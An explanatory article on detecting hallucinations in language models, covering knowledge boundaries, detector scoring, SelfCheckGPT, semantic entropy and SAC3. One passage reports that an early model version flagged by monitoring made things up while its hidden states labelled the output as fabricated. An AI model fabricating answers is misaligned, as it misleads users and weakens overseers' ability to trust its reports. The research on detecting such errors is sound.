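# Detecting hallucinations in language models by reworded questions, sampled answers and hidden-state classifiers

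## Hallucinations, knowledge boundaries and the scores used to judge a detector

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. It will answer almost any factual question fluently, but some of its answers are false. Researchers call these fluent but false answers hallucinations. A hallucination detector scores each answer by how likely it is to be false, without looking the answer up in an encyclopedia, a database or the web.

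A detector that has no external source to check an answer against must rely on evidence from the model. It can sample several answers to the same question and measure how well they agree (their self-consistency), or reword the question and check whether the answer changes. It can also ask a second model, the verifier model, the same question and compare its answer with that of the target model, the one being checked. Finally, it can read the numbers the target model computes while generating its answer. Each method relies on an assumption about how wrong answers differ from right ones, but there is more than one kind of wrong answer.

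### Invented answers and persistent ones

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The model did not know the date, so its answers were close to random, and anyone who repeats the question can see that they change.

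In their other example, Kalai and colleagues asked the model how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The right answer is 1, but the model answered 2 or 3 in all ten separate trials. These answers varied far less than the birthdays did, and a person who saw "2" several times in a row might take the agreement as a sign that it was correct. A persistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats across samples and across wordings of the question. Such errors are hard to catch for any detector that relies on disagreement. Kalai and colleagues report only one wording, so their example shows repetition across samples but not across wordings.

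Some errors recur in later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report for that model, describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual mistake. One of the test's two measures is how often the new model repeats the flagged mistake. GPT-6 Astra did so significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Factual error and unfaithfulness to a text

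A model can also misreport what a user has just given it. If a contract sets a deadline of 1 March and the model's summary says 1 May, the summary is unfaithful to the document, regardless of any facts outside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, treats misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages as a separate failure called "input hallucination". Older taxonomies make a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. The letter count is intrinsic under that scheme because the word is in the prompt.

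If a supplied article contains a wrong date, a model that copies it is faithful to the article but factually wrong, and silently correcting the date would make the model right but unfaithful. The detectors covered here are designed to find factual errors, so "hallucination" will mean only a factual error, and "unfaithfulness" will mean a departure from a supplied text.

Theorists sometimes use a third definition, which doesn't depend on truth. In the framework that *Innovation* (2026) takes from earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is a statement that the distribution of training documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it generates a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true, so repeating a falsehood from Wikipedia doesn't count. The difference matters for detectors because a model that has learned a common falsehood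 may show no sign of uncertainty when it repeats it.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of a model's production. The first is pretraining, in which the developer fits the model to a large collection of text. Their argument compares writing with a simpler task, that of judging whether a given statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and imagine a test that is half valid statements from the training text and half errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test: count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of the test that the model gets wrong in this way, then the rate err at which the model generates errors obeys

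err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last two terms are usually small, so the bound depends mainly on the first. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining keeps this gap small. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because it is a very poor model of its training text. When a fact follows no pattern and is absent from the training text, the model cannot distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, so err_iiv is close to one half and the bound on err is close to 1.

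More concretely, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is true even if the training text contains no false sentences.

The theorem accounts well for the scattered birthdays, but because it assumes clean text, it does not model a falsehood that thousands of web pages repeat. Kalai and colleagues do expect real, noisy text to push error rates higher still. Their account also covers errors that arise when a model represents a pattern badly, which seems a better explanation of the miscounted Ds than missing facts.

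After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant. This removes some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but leaves an incentive to guess, because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model tuned for high scores should always guess. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a guess with chance p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only when p exceeds one half. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks rescored along these lines, and doubt that adding a few specialized hallucination tests would change much.

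### How often current models are wrong

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers by scoring them minus one, with plus one for a correct answer and zero for an abstention. Anthropic ran the benchmark's public questions on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with no web search allowed, and reported a net score of 0.57. This score is the correct share minus the wrong share, and the two shares cannot add up to more than 1, so Mythos 5.1 answered at most 21.5% of the questions wrongly. The same limit applies to its error rate on only the questions it attempted. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for nearly the same net score.

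These are specialist questions without reference material, so the rate in everyday use may be quite different. OpenAI similarly warns that the user-flagged conversations in its own test are especially prone to error, with rates far above those in production.

Published "hallucination rates" also need care because of their denominator. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions, which leaves out correct answers. If a model gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30, it is wrong on 10% of the questions and 14% of the answers it gives, but its hallucination rate is 25%. The measure depends heavily on how readily a model abstains. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page lists rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well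 below Fable 5* gives 50% for Claude Opus 5 and attributes this to the model answering more often when it is uncertain. For a detector, the useful figure is the 14%, the share of wrong answers among those it will have to score.

### The knowledge boundary

The knowledge boundary of a model is the line between questions that it can answer correctly and those that it cannot. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, define it in nearly these terms, by questions that a model can answer confidently and accurately and questions that it cannot. They also note that earlier surveys distinguish knowledge that holds under any prompt from knowledge that depends on the prompt. An example of each possibility helps:

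- "What is the capital of France?" A capable model gives the right answer under any reasonable wording.
- "Counting overseas territories, which country has the most time zones?" The answer is France. One can imagine a model that gets this right, but answers "Russia" when the user writes "Name the country with the most time zones, overseas territories included."
- "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday?" On the evidence of three wrong dates in three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 probably fails here under every wording.

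Rewording can work as a test because of cases like the time-zone one. The model contains some correct knowledge, but only some phrasings retrieve it, so the answers conflict. Researchers have measured how common such wording-dependent answers are. The birthday case may also produce conflicting answers, since the model generates a new made-up date each time. But a question beyond the knowledge boundary can just as easily produce the same wrong answer under every wording, in which case rewording doesn't expose the error.

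A question can lie outside a model's knowledge boundary even when its answer is public and in the training text. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, a set of 1,032 questions with no definite answer ("Are we alone in the universe?") and 2,337 answerable ones. The answerable questions came from quiz datasets and could be settled using Wikipedia, so the researchers reasoned that models trained on Wikipedia plausibly had the knowledge to answer them. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, answered 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly.

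That study mainly measured whether a model's replies express uncertainty when a question is unanswerable. On the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, GPT-4 reached 75.47% and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. Both figures come from samples of 100 questions, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The figures also concern questions nobody can answer, whereas a hallucination detector mostly handles questions that have a correct answer the model lacks.

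### What a detector can read

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same question yields the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at 0.5, and about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at 2.

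A detector that compares several answers to one fixed question needs sampling at a temperature above zero, and its results depend on the temperature chosen. Even wild guesses look consistent at a very low temperature, while at a very high one the model starts to make mistakes on questions it would otherwise answer correctly.

The token probabilities also carry information, which is commonly summarized by their entropy, −Σ P(w) log P(w), summed over the tokens w in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. Wang and Lu use it to classify questions as inside or outside the model's knowledge boundary. They tested this rule on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, averaging its accuracy on the answerable ones with its success at marking the others as unknown. It scored between 66.6% and 70.2%, which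 was the best of eight methods on every set but far from a clean separation. One reason to expect errors is that a token probability measures how likely a piece of text is as a continuation. Entropy can therefore be high when there are two likely phrasings of a true answer, and low when the model gives a false one.

A language model computes its token probabilities through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes it to the next layer. The model derives the probabilities from the last layer's list. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct. They hope that hidden states separate true from false answers better than the model's output does. Anthropic has reported some anecdotal support for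 this. Its researchers used a tool that translates hidden states into plain-language descriptions. They ran it mostly on transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1 that monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one recurring pattern, the model made something up and the description of its hidden state called it fabricated. Flagged transcripts can't show how often this happens, and the tool's descriptions may be inaccurate.

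These sources of evidence correspond to three levels of access to the model. A black-box detector needs only the model's output text, so it works on any model that can be queried. A gray-box detector also needs the token probabilities, which some commercial services supply and others withhold. A white-box detector needs the hidden states, which in practice are available only to people who run the model themselves or develop it. Authors do not always use the labels this way. Wang and Lu call their target model a black box, but their method is gray-box in the sense used here because its entropy calculation uses token probabilities.

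### Scoring the detector

A detector gives each answer a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an answer counts as suspect. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without settling on one threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong answers that the detector flags against the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

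Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two right answers scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The AUROC is the fraction of wrong-right pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half a pair. There are six pairs here. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 score higher than both right answers, which puts four pairs in the correct order. The wrong answer at 0.2 scores higher than the right answer at 0.1 but lower than the one at 0.4, which adds one more. Five of the six pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A detector based on disagreement between samples gives a persistent error a low score, like the 0.2 here, because the samples agree. It therefore ranks the error as safer than a right answer on which the samples disagreed.

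AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, because it compares one wrong answer with one right answer at a time. How common errors are does matter to users, who care about precision, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall, the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision at each wrong answer, and take the average. In the small case the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, which gives 0.92. This is not directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.83, because the guessing level for PR-AUC is not 0.5 but the share of wrong answers in the test set, here three out of five, or 0.6.

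If each right answer is replaced with ten that have the same score, the AUROC stays at 0.83, with 50 of 60 pairs in order. The last of the three precisions drops from 3/4 to 3/13, so the PR-AUC falls to 0.74, even though the detector hasn't changed. The guessing level falls to 0.13. PR-AUC values from test sets with different error rates are therefore not comparable, and a PR-AUC means very little without the share of wrong answers.

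The same effect determines whether a detector is useful in practice. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers with a detector that, at its chosen threshold, catches 80% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of right ones. The middle row uses the ceiling for Mythos 5.1.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |
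| 21.5% | 172 of 215 | about 79 of 785 | 69% |
| 40% | 320 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 84% |

When the model's error rate is 40%, which a weak model can easily reach on a hard test, five in six flags are correct. At a 5% error rate only three in ten are, and a user who checks every flag will soon stop. To reach 80% precision at that rate while still catching 40 of the 50 errors in 1,000 answers, the detector could flag at most 10 of the 950 right answers, or about 1%.

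## Semantic entropy, which samples answers to one question and groups them by meaning

The simplest black-box check is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. Its answers should agree if it has learned the relevant fact and vary if it has to guess. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) built *SelfCheckGPT*, an early hallucination detector, on this assumption. Semantic entropy rests on the same assumption but measures how much the answers vary in meaning, regardless of their wording.

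### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT checks a long answer one sentence at a time. It sends the original request to the model N more times at a temperature of 1, then tests whether the new samples support each sentence of the first answer. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making that comparison:

- The BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample, using a similarity score from a small language model, and averages over the samples.
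- The question-answering variant turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and counts how often the samples lead to a different choice than the original answer does.
- The n-gram variant counts words across the samples and scores the sentence by its rarest word.
- The NLI variant uses a natural language inference classifier, a small model trained to label one text as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards another. The risk score is the average probability that a sample contradicts the sentence.
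- The prompt variant shows a large language model one sample at a time and asks whether it supports the sentence. "No" counts as 1 and "yes" as 0, so a sentence that 15 of 20 samples fail to support scores 0.75.

For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators judged 27.0% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33.1% partly wrong and 39.9% entirely wrong. The detector drew 20 samples per passage. The table gives PR-AUC for two tasks. The first is finding sentences that are partly or entirely wrong. The second, which is harder, is finding only the entirely wrong sentences, after excluding passages that GPT-3 invented from start to finish.

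| Method | Any false sentence | Harder task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.297 |
| Best score from GPT-3's token probabilities | 0.875 | 0.389 |
| BERTScore | 0.820 | 0.460 |
| Question answering | 0.843 | 0.401 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.410 |
| NLI | 0.925 | 0.452 |
| Prompt | 0.934 | 0.532 |

The 0.934 is less impressive than it looks, because nearly three quarters of the sentences were false. Manakul and colleagues also ran the prompt variant with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the samples. This barely changed the first score (0.936) but raised the second from 0.532 to 0.653. On the harder task, then, checking sentences against other samples worked clearly worse than checking them against a reference text.

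The prompt variant also takes a lot of computation, at 20 model calls for every sentence. With four samples instead of 20, its correlation with human scores for whole passages fell only from 0.783 to 0.765. The rarest-word variant takes almost no computation once the samples exist, and a later detector, *SelfCheck-Eval*, includes a version of it that pools the counts of near-synonyms.

### From wordings to meanings

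Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, started from a weakness of ordinary entropy. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Adding the two Paris answers together gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how little doubt there is. Semantic entropy is the entropy after this kind of merging. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, revised the method and tested it on a larger scale in *Nature*. It has four steps:

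1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the reverse fails, so these two do not count as equivalent. The test takes the question into account, since "Paris" asserts nothing on its own.
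3. Build clusters. Take the answers in order and compare each with the first member of every existing cluster. If each entails the other, the answer joins that cluster, and if it matches none it starts a new one.
4. Estimate the probability P(C) of each cluster C and compute SE = −Σ P(C) ln P(C), summed over the clusters.

There are two ways to estimate P(C). The discrete version, which is black-box, uses the fraction of answers in each cluster, so a cluster with six of the ten answers gets 0.6. The gray-box version scores each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities rather than their product, which would penalize long answers. It then adds up the scores within each cluster and divides by the total over all clusters. The 2023 paper used a cruder estimate of the entropy, which averaged −log P(C) over the clusters and so gave a rare meaning the same weight as a common one.

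The time-zone question makes a convenient example. Ten samples come back, with France (the right answer) six times, Russia three times and the United States once. Counting gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where the nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms. Ten different countries would give ln 10 = 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers give 0, and this holds just as well if all ten are "Russia".

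Using the probability version can change the first entropy figure. If each France answer has a length-adjusted probability of 0.5, each Russia answer 0.3 and the United States answer 0.2, the cluster totals are 3.0, 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing each total by their sum, 4.1, gives shares of 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05, and the entropy drops to 0.71.

Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so a user who received "Russia" sees the same 0.90 as one who received "France". SelfCheckGPT scores each answer separately. If it compared answers with the samples perfectly, it would give "Russia" 0.7, because seven of the ten samples fail to support it, and "France" 0.4.

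### Splitting long answers into claims and questions

A biography contains dozens of facts, and different samples will contain different ones. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't help much, because the new sentence may be about the person's family where the old one was about their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use a language model to list the factual claims in the passage and write six questions that each claim could answer. If the claim is that a chemist studied in Leeds, one question might be "Where did she study?" The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, and the detector computes semantic entropy over those three answers plus the original claim. The claim's risk score is the average entropy over its six questions.

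Farquhar and colleagues tested the discrete version of semantic entropy on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. The method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the regenerated answers. Showing it the answers first gave slightly higher accuracy than semantic entropy among the claims left after discarding the riskiest 20% or more. The researchers say the main source of errors is the question-writing step, since the questions sometimes miss the point of the claim. The procedure needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims.

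### How well it works on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from before the chatbot era. With the 30-billion-parameter version, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage. On TriviaQA, the ten samples fell into 3.89 clusters on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right, and the number of clusters alone gave an AUROC of 0.79. Semantic entropy had a real but modest advantage over length-adjusted entropy without clustering on these mostly short answers, scoring 0.828 on TriviaQA against 0.802.

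Farquhar and colleagues moved to sentence-length answers, where wording varies more. They used six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary-school word problems). They withheld any supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and once at 0.1, and GPT-4 graded the 0.1 answer against the reference answer. GPT-3.5 judged entailment.

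The comparison included three other detectors. Naive entropy skips the clustering. P(True), from earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, shows the model its own sampled answers and its best answer and reads off the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether that answer is right. Embedding regression is a simple probe, a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

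| Detector | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version performed about as well as the version that uses probabilities. The probe performed worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. Semantic entropy doesn't have this problem because it needs no training.

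Farquhar and colleagues take the probe's weaker performance as a sign that confabulations are a principal category of error. By "confabulation" they mean an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random seed. Semantic entropy detects only these arbitrary errors, yet it outperformed the probe, which could in principle also learn to detect persistent ones. The inference seems weak, since a logistic regression fitted to 400 examples per dataset may be a poor probe.

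### When do two answers mean the same thing?

The accuracy of semantic entropy depends on the entailment test used to group the answers. If the test separates answers that agree, entropy rises and the detector can flag a correct answer. Merging answers that differ lowers entropy, which can make the detector miss a wrong answer.

Splitting mostly happens when answers differ in detail. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the strict test put them in separate clusters and the method predicted a confabulation. An even split between two such clusters gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though the model has no real uncertainty. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Several samples named Canberra as the capital of Australia, then added invented history or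 statistics that differed from sample to sample. The entropy was near its maximum although almost every sample agreed on the capital. The paper's solution was to extract a short answer from each sample and cluster only those answers. This works when the user wants only the name of the capital, but it hides the invented details, which are also hallucinations.

Another remedy is to loosen the test. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions about images, instructs its entailment judge to ignore differences in wording or level of detail. A looser test would group the BSkyB answers correctly, but it can also merge contradictory answers. "1998" is compatible with both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998", so if "1998" is the first member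 of a cluster, both dates can join it.

The order of the answers can affect the clusters even under the strict test. If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C, but a fallible classifier's judgments may not follow this rule. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might depend on which answer comes first. *VISTA* compares every pair and joins all answers connected by a chain of matches. This removes the dependence on order, but a single false match can merge two whole clusters.

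Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 TriviaQA cases by hand and found that their classifier was right in 92.7% of them. At a temperature of 1.5, where the model produced many nonsensical answers, accuracy on a sample of 100 fell to 61%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic clusters with a person's on questions with several right answers. Where the answers had more than one meaning, an NLI classifier agreed with the person on 85% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 84%.

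Clustering by entailment may not be worthwhile for very short answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of the normalized text with entailment clustering on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and AUROC fell by 0.011 to 0.026 for every agreement-based method. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. The entailment classifier was small, and a stronger model might well have done better.

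Researchers also disagree about whether the classifier should read the question. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* found that wrapping answers in a question-and-answer template made a standard classifier miss entailments even between nearly identical answers, apparently because the format was so unlike its training data. McCabe and colleagues likewise left the question out.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) address the problem most systematically, in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They gave NLI classifiers pairs of correct answers of very different length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence with the same meaning. The average similarity was only 0.29, where 1 is full equivalence. General-purpose sentence encoders, which convert similar texts into similar lists of numbers, made the opposite error and rated a correct answer and a copy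 with the key fact changed as 0.91 similar.

Hoche and colleagues therefore trained an encoder specifically to compare the meanings of answers. They sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B and had another model grade them as right or wrong. Two right answers to a question should mean the same thing, while a right and a wrong one should not, so the grades are enough to build the training pairs. Training penalizes the encoder unless two right answers are more similar than a right and a wrong one by at least 0.2. In use, the encoder processes each answer once, together with the question, and two answers share a cluster if their similarity is above 0.5. Comparing the answers to one question took 0.03 seconds instead of 1.18.

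With the new encoder, the mean AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with questions about images. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.577 to 0.840. The baseline there was barely better than guessing, and far below the 0.83 that Kuhn and colleagues had reported on the same dataset with a different model and shorter answers. An off-the-shelf classifier seems able to make the method much less effective when answers vary in length. But the baseline used an NLI classifier as the judge rather than a large model like GPT-3.5, so the gain over the best earlier version of semantic entropy is probably smaller. The encoder also makes the method partly dependent on labels, since its training needs graded answers.

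### How many samples are enough?

Kuhn and colleagues found no significant gain beyond ten samples, and *Anchor and Check* found that ten were no better than five. But ten samples estimate the entropy itself poorly. They often miss rare meanings, so the measured entropy is too low on average. McCabe and colleagues confirmed this for five models by comparing the entropy from small samples with the entropy from 100 answers.

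Their correction comes from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species a survey has missed. If k meanings turn up in n samples and f₁ of them appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number of meanings is kn/(n − f₁). For the time-zone example this is 3 × 10/(10 − 1), or about 3.3, so there may be slightly more variety than the sample contained. A standard entropy formula that allows for unseen meanings raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats. The Good–Turing estimate is undefined when all ten answers differ in meaning, because the denominator is zero. McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate, based on graded similarity between the answers, that still works in that case.

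The corrected entropy came closer to the 100-sample value on all four datasets and ranked above ordinary semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers. The estimated number of meanings, used directly as a risk score, did even better. Both standard versions of semantic entropy ranked between seventh and eleventh among the eleven methods compared. The largest model in these tests had 12 billion parameters. Underestimating entropy doesn't lower AUROC if it affects all questions alike, which may be why adding more samples helps so little.

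Even ten samples multiply the cost of every answer, and researchers have since trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state.

### Does a model that doesn't know really scatter?

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, tested a closely related assumption on GPT-3. They took its most probable answer to about 2,000 questions from two datasets, then made it answer again after an opening such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". A single extra call was enough to show a difference between right and wrong answers. GPT-3 repeated its right answers 83% to 90% of the time and its wrong ones 33% to 48%, depending on the opening and the dataset.

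A large minority of wrong answers were also stable, though. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, GPT-3 answered 34.5% of 1,000 questions correctly. With "It must be", 82.8% of the right answers and 32.9% of the wrong ones were stable. About 286 right answers and 215 wrong ones therefore passed the test, so about 43% of the answers that passed were false. A more accurate model would have a better ratio of right to wrong answers, but its stable errors would still pass.

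Semantic entropy can also miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. When DeepSeek-V3 miscounted Ds, every answer was 2 or 3, so the entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This is lower than the 0.90 nats in the time-zone example, where the most common answer was right. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such cases from what they set out to detect, and in the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the *Nature* paper, Farquhar said the method won't catch consistent mistakes.

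Semantic entropy also generally fails to detect answers that contradict or go beyond a passage supplied in the prompt. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) found this on six open models, although the method worked for gaps in knowledge. This may be because a model that misreads a passage tends to misread it the same way in every sample.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a model's answers differ but are all correct. One question McCabe and colleagues used, "Name a piece of classical music composed by Ludwig van Beethoven", has hundreds of right answers. A model could name ten different pieces and score the full 2.30 nats without a single mistake. A user can avoid this by asking only questions with one right answer, but that doesn't help detect errors the model repeats across samples, which was the objection to self-consistency that led to SAC3.

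## SAC3, which rewords the question and asks a second model

SAC3 (short for "semantic-aware cross-check consistency") is a black-box detector. It puts reworded versions of a question to both the target model and a second model, then compares their answers with the original answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*SAC3*, 2023) designed it after finding that ordinary self-checking can pass false answers and flag true ones.

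### Consistent but wrong, inconsistent but right

Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether pi is smaller than 3.2, and it kept answering no, even though pi is about 3.14. Comparing the sampled answers with each other misses this error, so agreement among samples doesn't guarantee that an answer is true.

An answer can also be right when the model's sampled answers disagree with it. ChatGPT was asked whether any US senator had represented a particular state and attended a particular college. It answered correctly at a temperature of zero but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature. A self-check would compare the right answer with those wrong samples and wrongly flag it as a hallucination.

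Two examples can't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues accept that inconsistency and error go together on some tasks. How well a self-check works seems to depend on the kind of error. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), agreement among five samples detected errors with an AUROC of about 0.84 when the model drew little on knowledge of the subject, but only about 0.62 when the errors came from learned associations.

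Zhang and colleagues sort the errors that self-checking misses into two kinds. A question-level hallucination is a wrong answer that a model gives consistently to one wording of a question but not to others, so it is not fully persistent. A model-level hallucination is a wrong answer that one model gives to a question another model answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues even found questions that smaller models got right and larger ones got wrong.

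SAC3 assumes, as in the time-zone example, that the model knows the answer but may not produce it when the question is worded a particular way. In a 2024 MLOps Community talk, *Reliable Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, first author Jiaxin Zhang suggested that the user's question may be ambiguous or imprecise, and that a clearer version may help the model understand it. Asking a second model also assumes that this verifier either knows the answer or makes different mistakes than the first.

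### The three stages

SAC3 first prompts a GPT model to write k semantically equivalent versions of the question, with k set to ten in the main experiments. The model then checks whether each rewording means the same as the original, and SAC3 discards any that fail. A rewording that changes the meaning may have a different right answer. If a rewording of the time-zone question left out the overseas territories, for example, the right answer would change from France to Russia, and the detector would find a disagreement that isn't evidence against the original answer.

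In the second stage, the target model answers every rewording, while the verifier answers both the original question and every rewording. The target was usually GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues tried two open models as the verifier, Falcon-7b-instruct (7 billion parameters) and Guanaco-33b (33 billion).

The third stage compares all the new answers with the original one. SAC3 compares whole question-answer pairs, because the same answer can mean opposite things after different questions. Take these two pairs:

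- "Is 3691 a prime number?" "No."
- "Does 3691 have any factors other than 1 and itself?" "Yes."

Both question-answer pairs mean that 3691 is not prime, although one answer is "no" and the other is "yes". If the second answer were also "no", the answers would match but the pairs would contradict each other. Semantic entropy doesn't have this problem because it compares answers to the same question.

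A language model judges whether two pairs are equivalent. It replies "Yes" or "No" and gives the probability that its reply is correct. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the score that uses these probabilities, but it made only a small difference in most comparisons.

The code published by Intuit, the software company where Zhang works, may not make the full comparison. In the usage example in its *SAC3* repository (2023), the scoring call receives the original question, the original answer and the new answers, but not the reworded questions. A judge model given only these inputs would treat a "Yes" to a reworded question as an answer to "Is 3691 a prime number?" and wrongly find a contradiction. Zhang and colleagues may have used different code for their experiments.

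### The scores

Let x₀ be the original question, x₁ to x_k the rewordings, and P₀ the pair formed by x₀ and the answer under test. Tᵢ(x) is the target's i-th answer to question x, and Vᵢ(x) is the verifier's. For another question-answer pair P, d(P₀, P) is 0 if the judge finds the two pairs equivalent and 1 otherwise. The first four scores are averages of d, so 0 means full agreement with the original answer and 1 means full disagreement.

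- SC2 = (1/n_s) Σᵢ d(P₀, (x₀, Tᵢ(x₀))). This is the plain self-check, with n_s new answers from the target to the original question.
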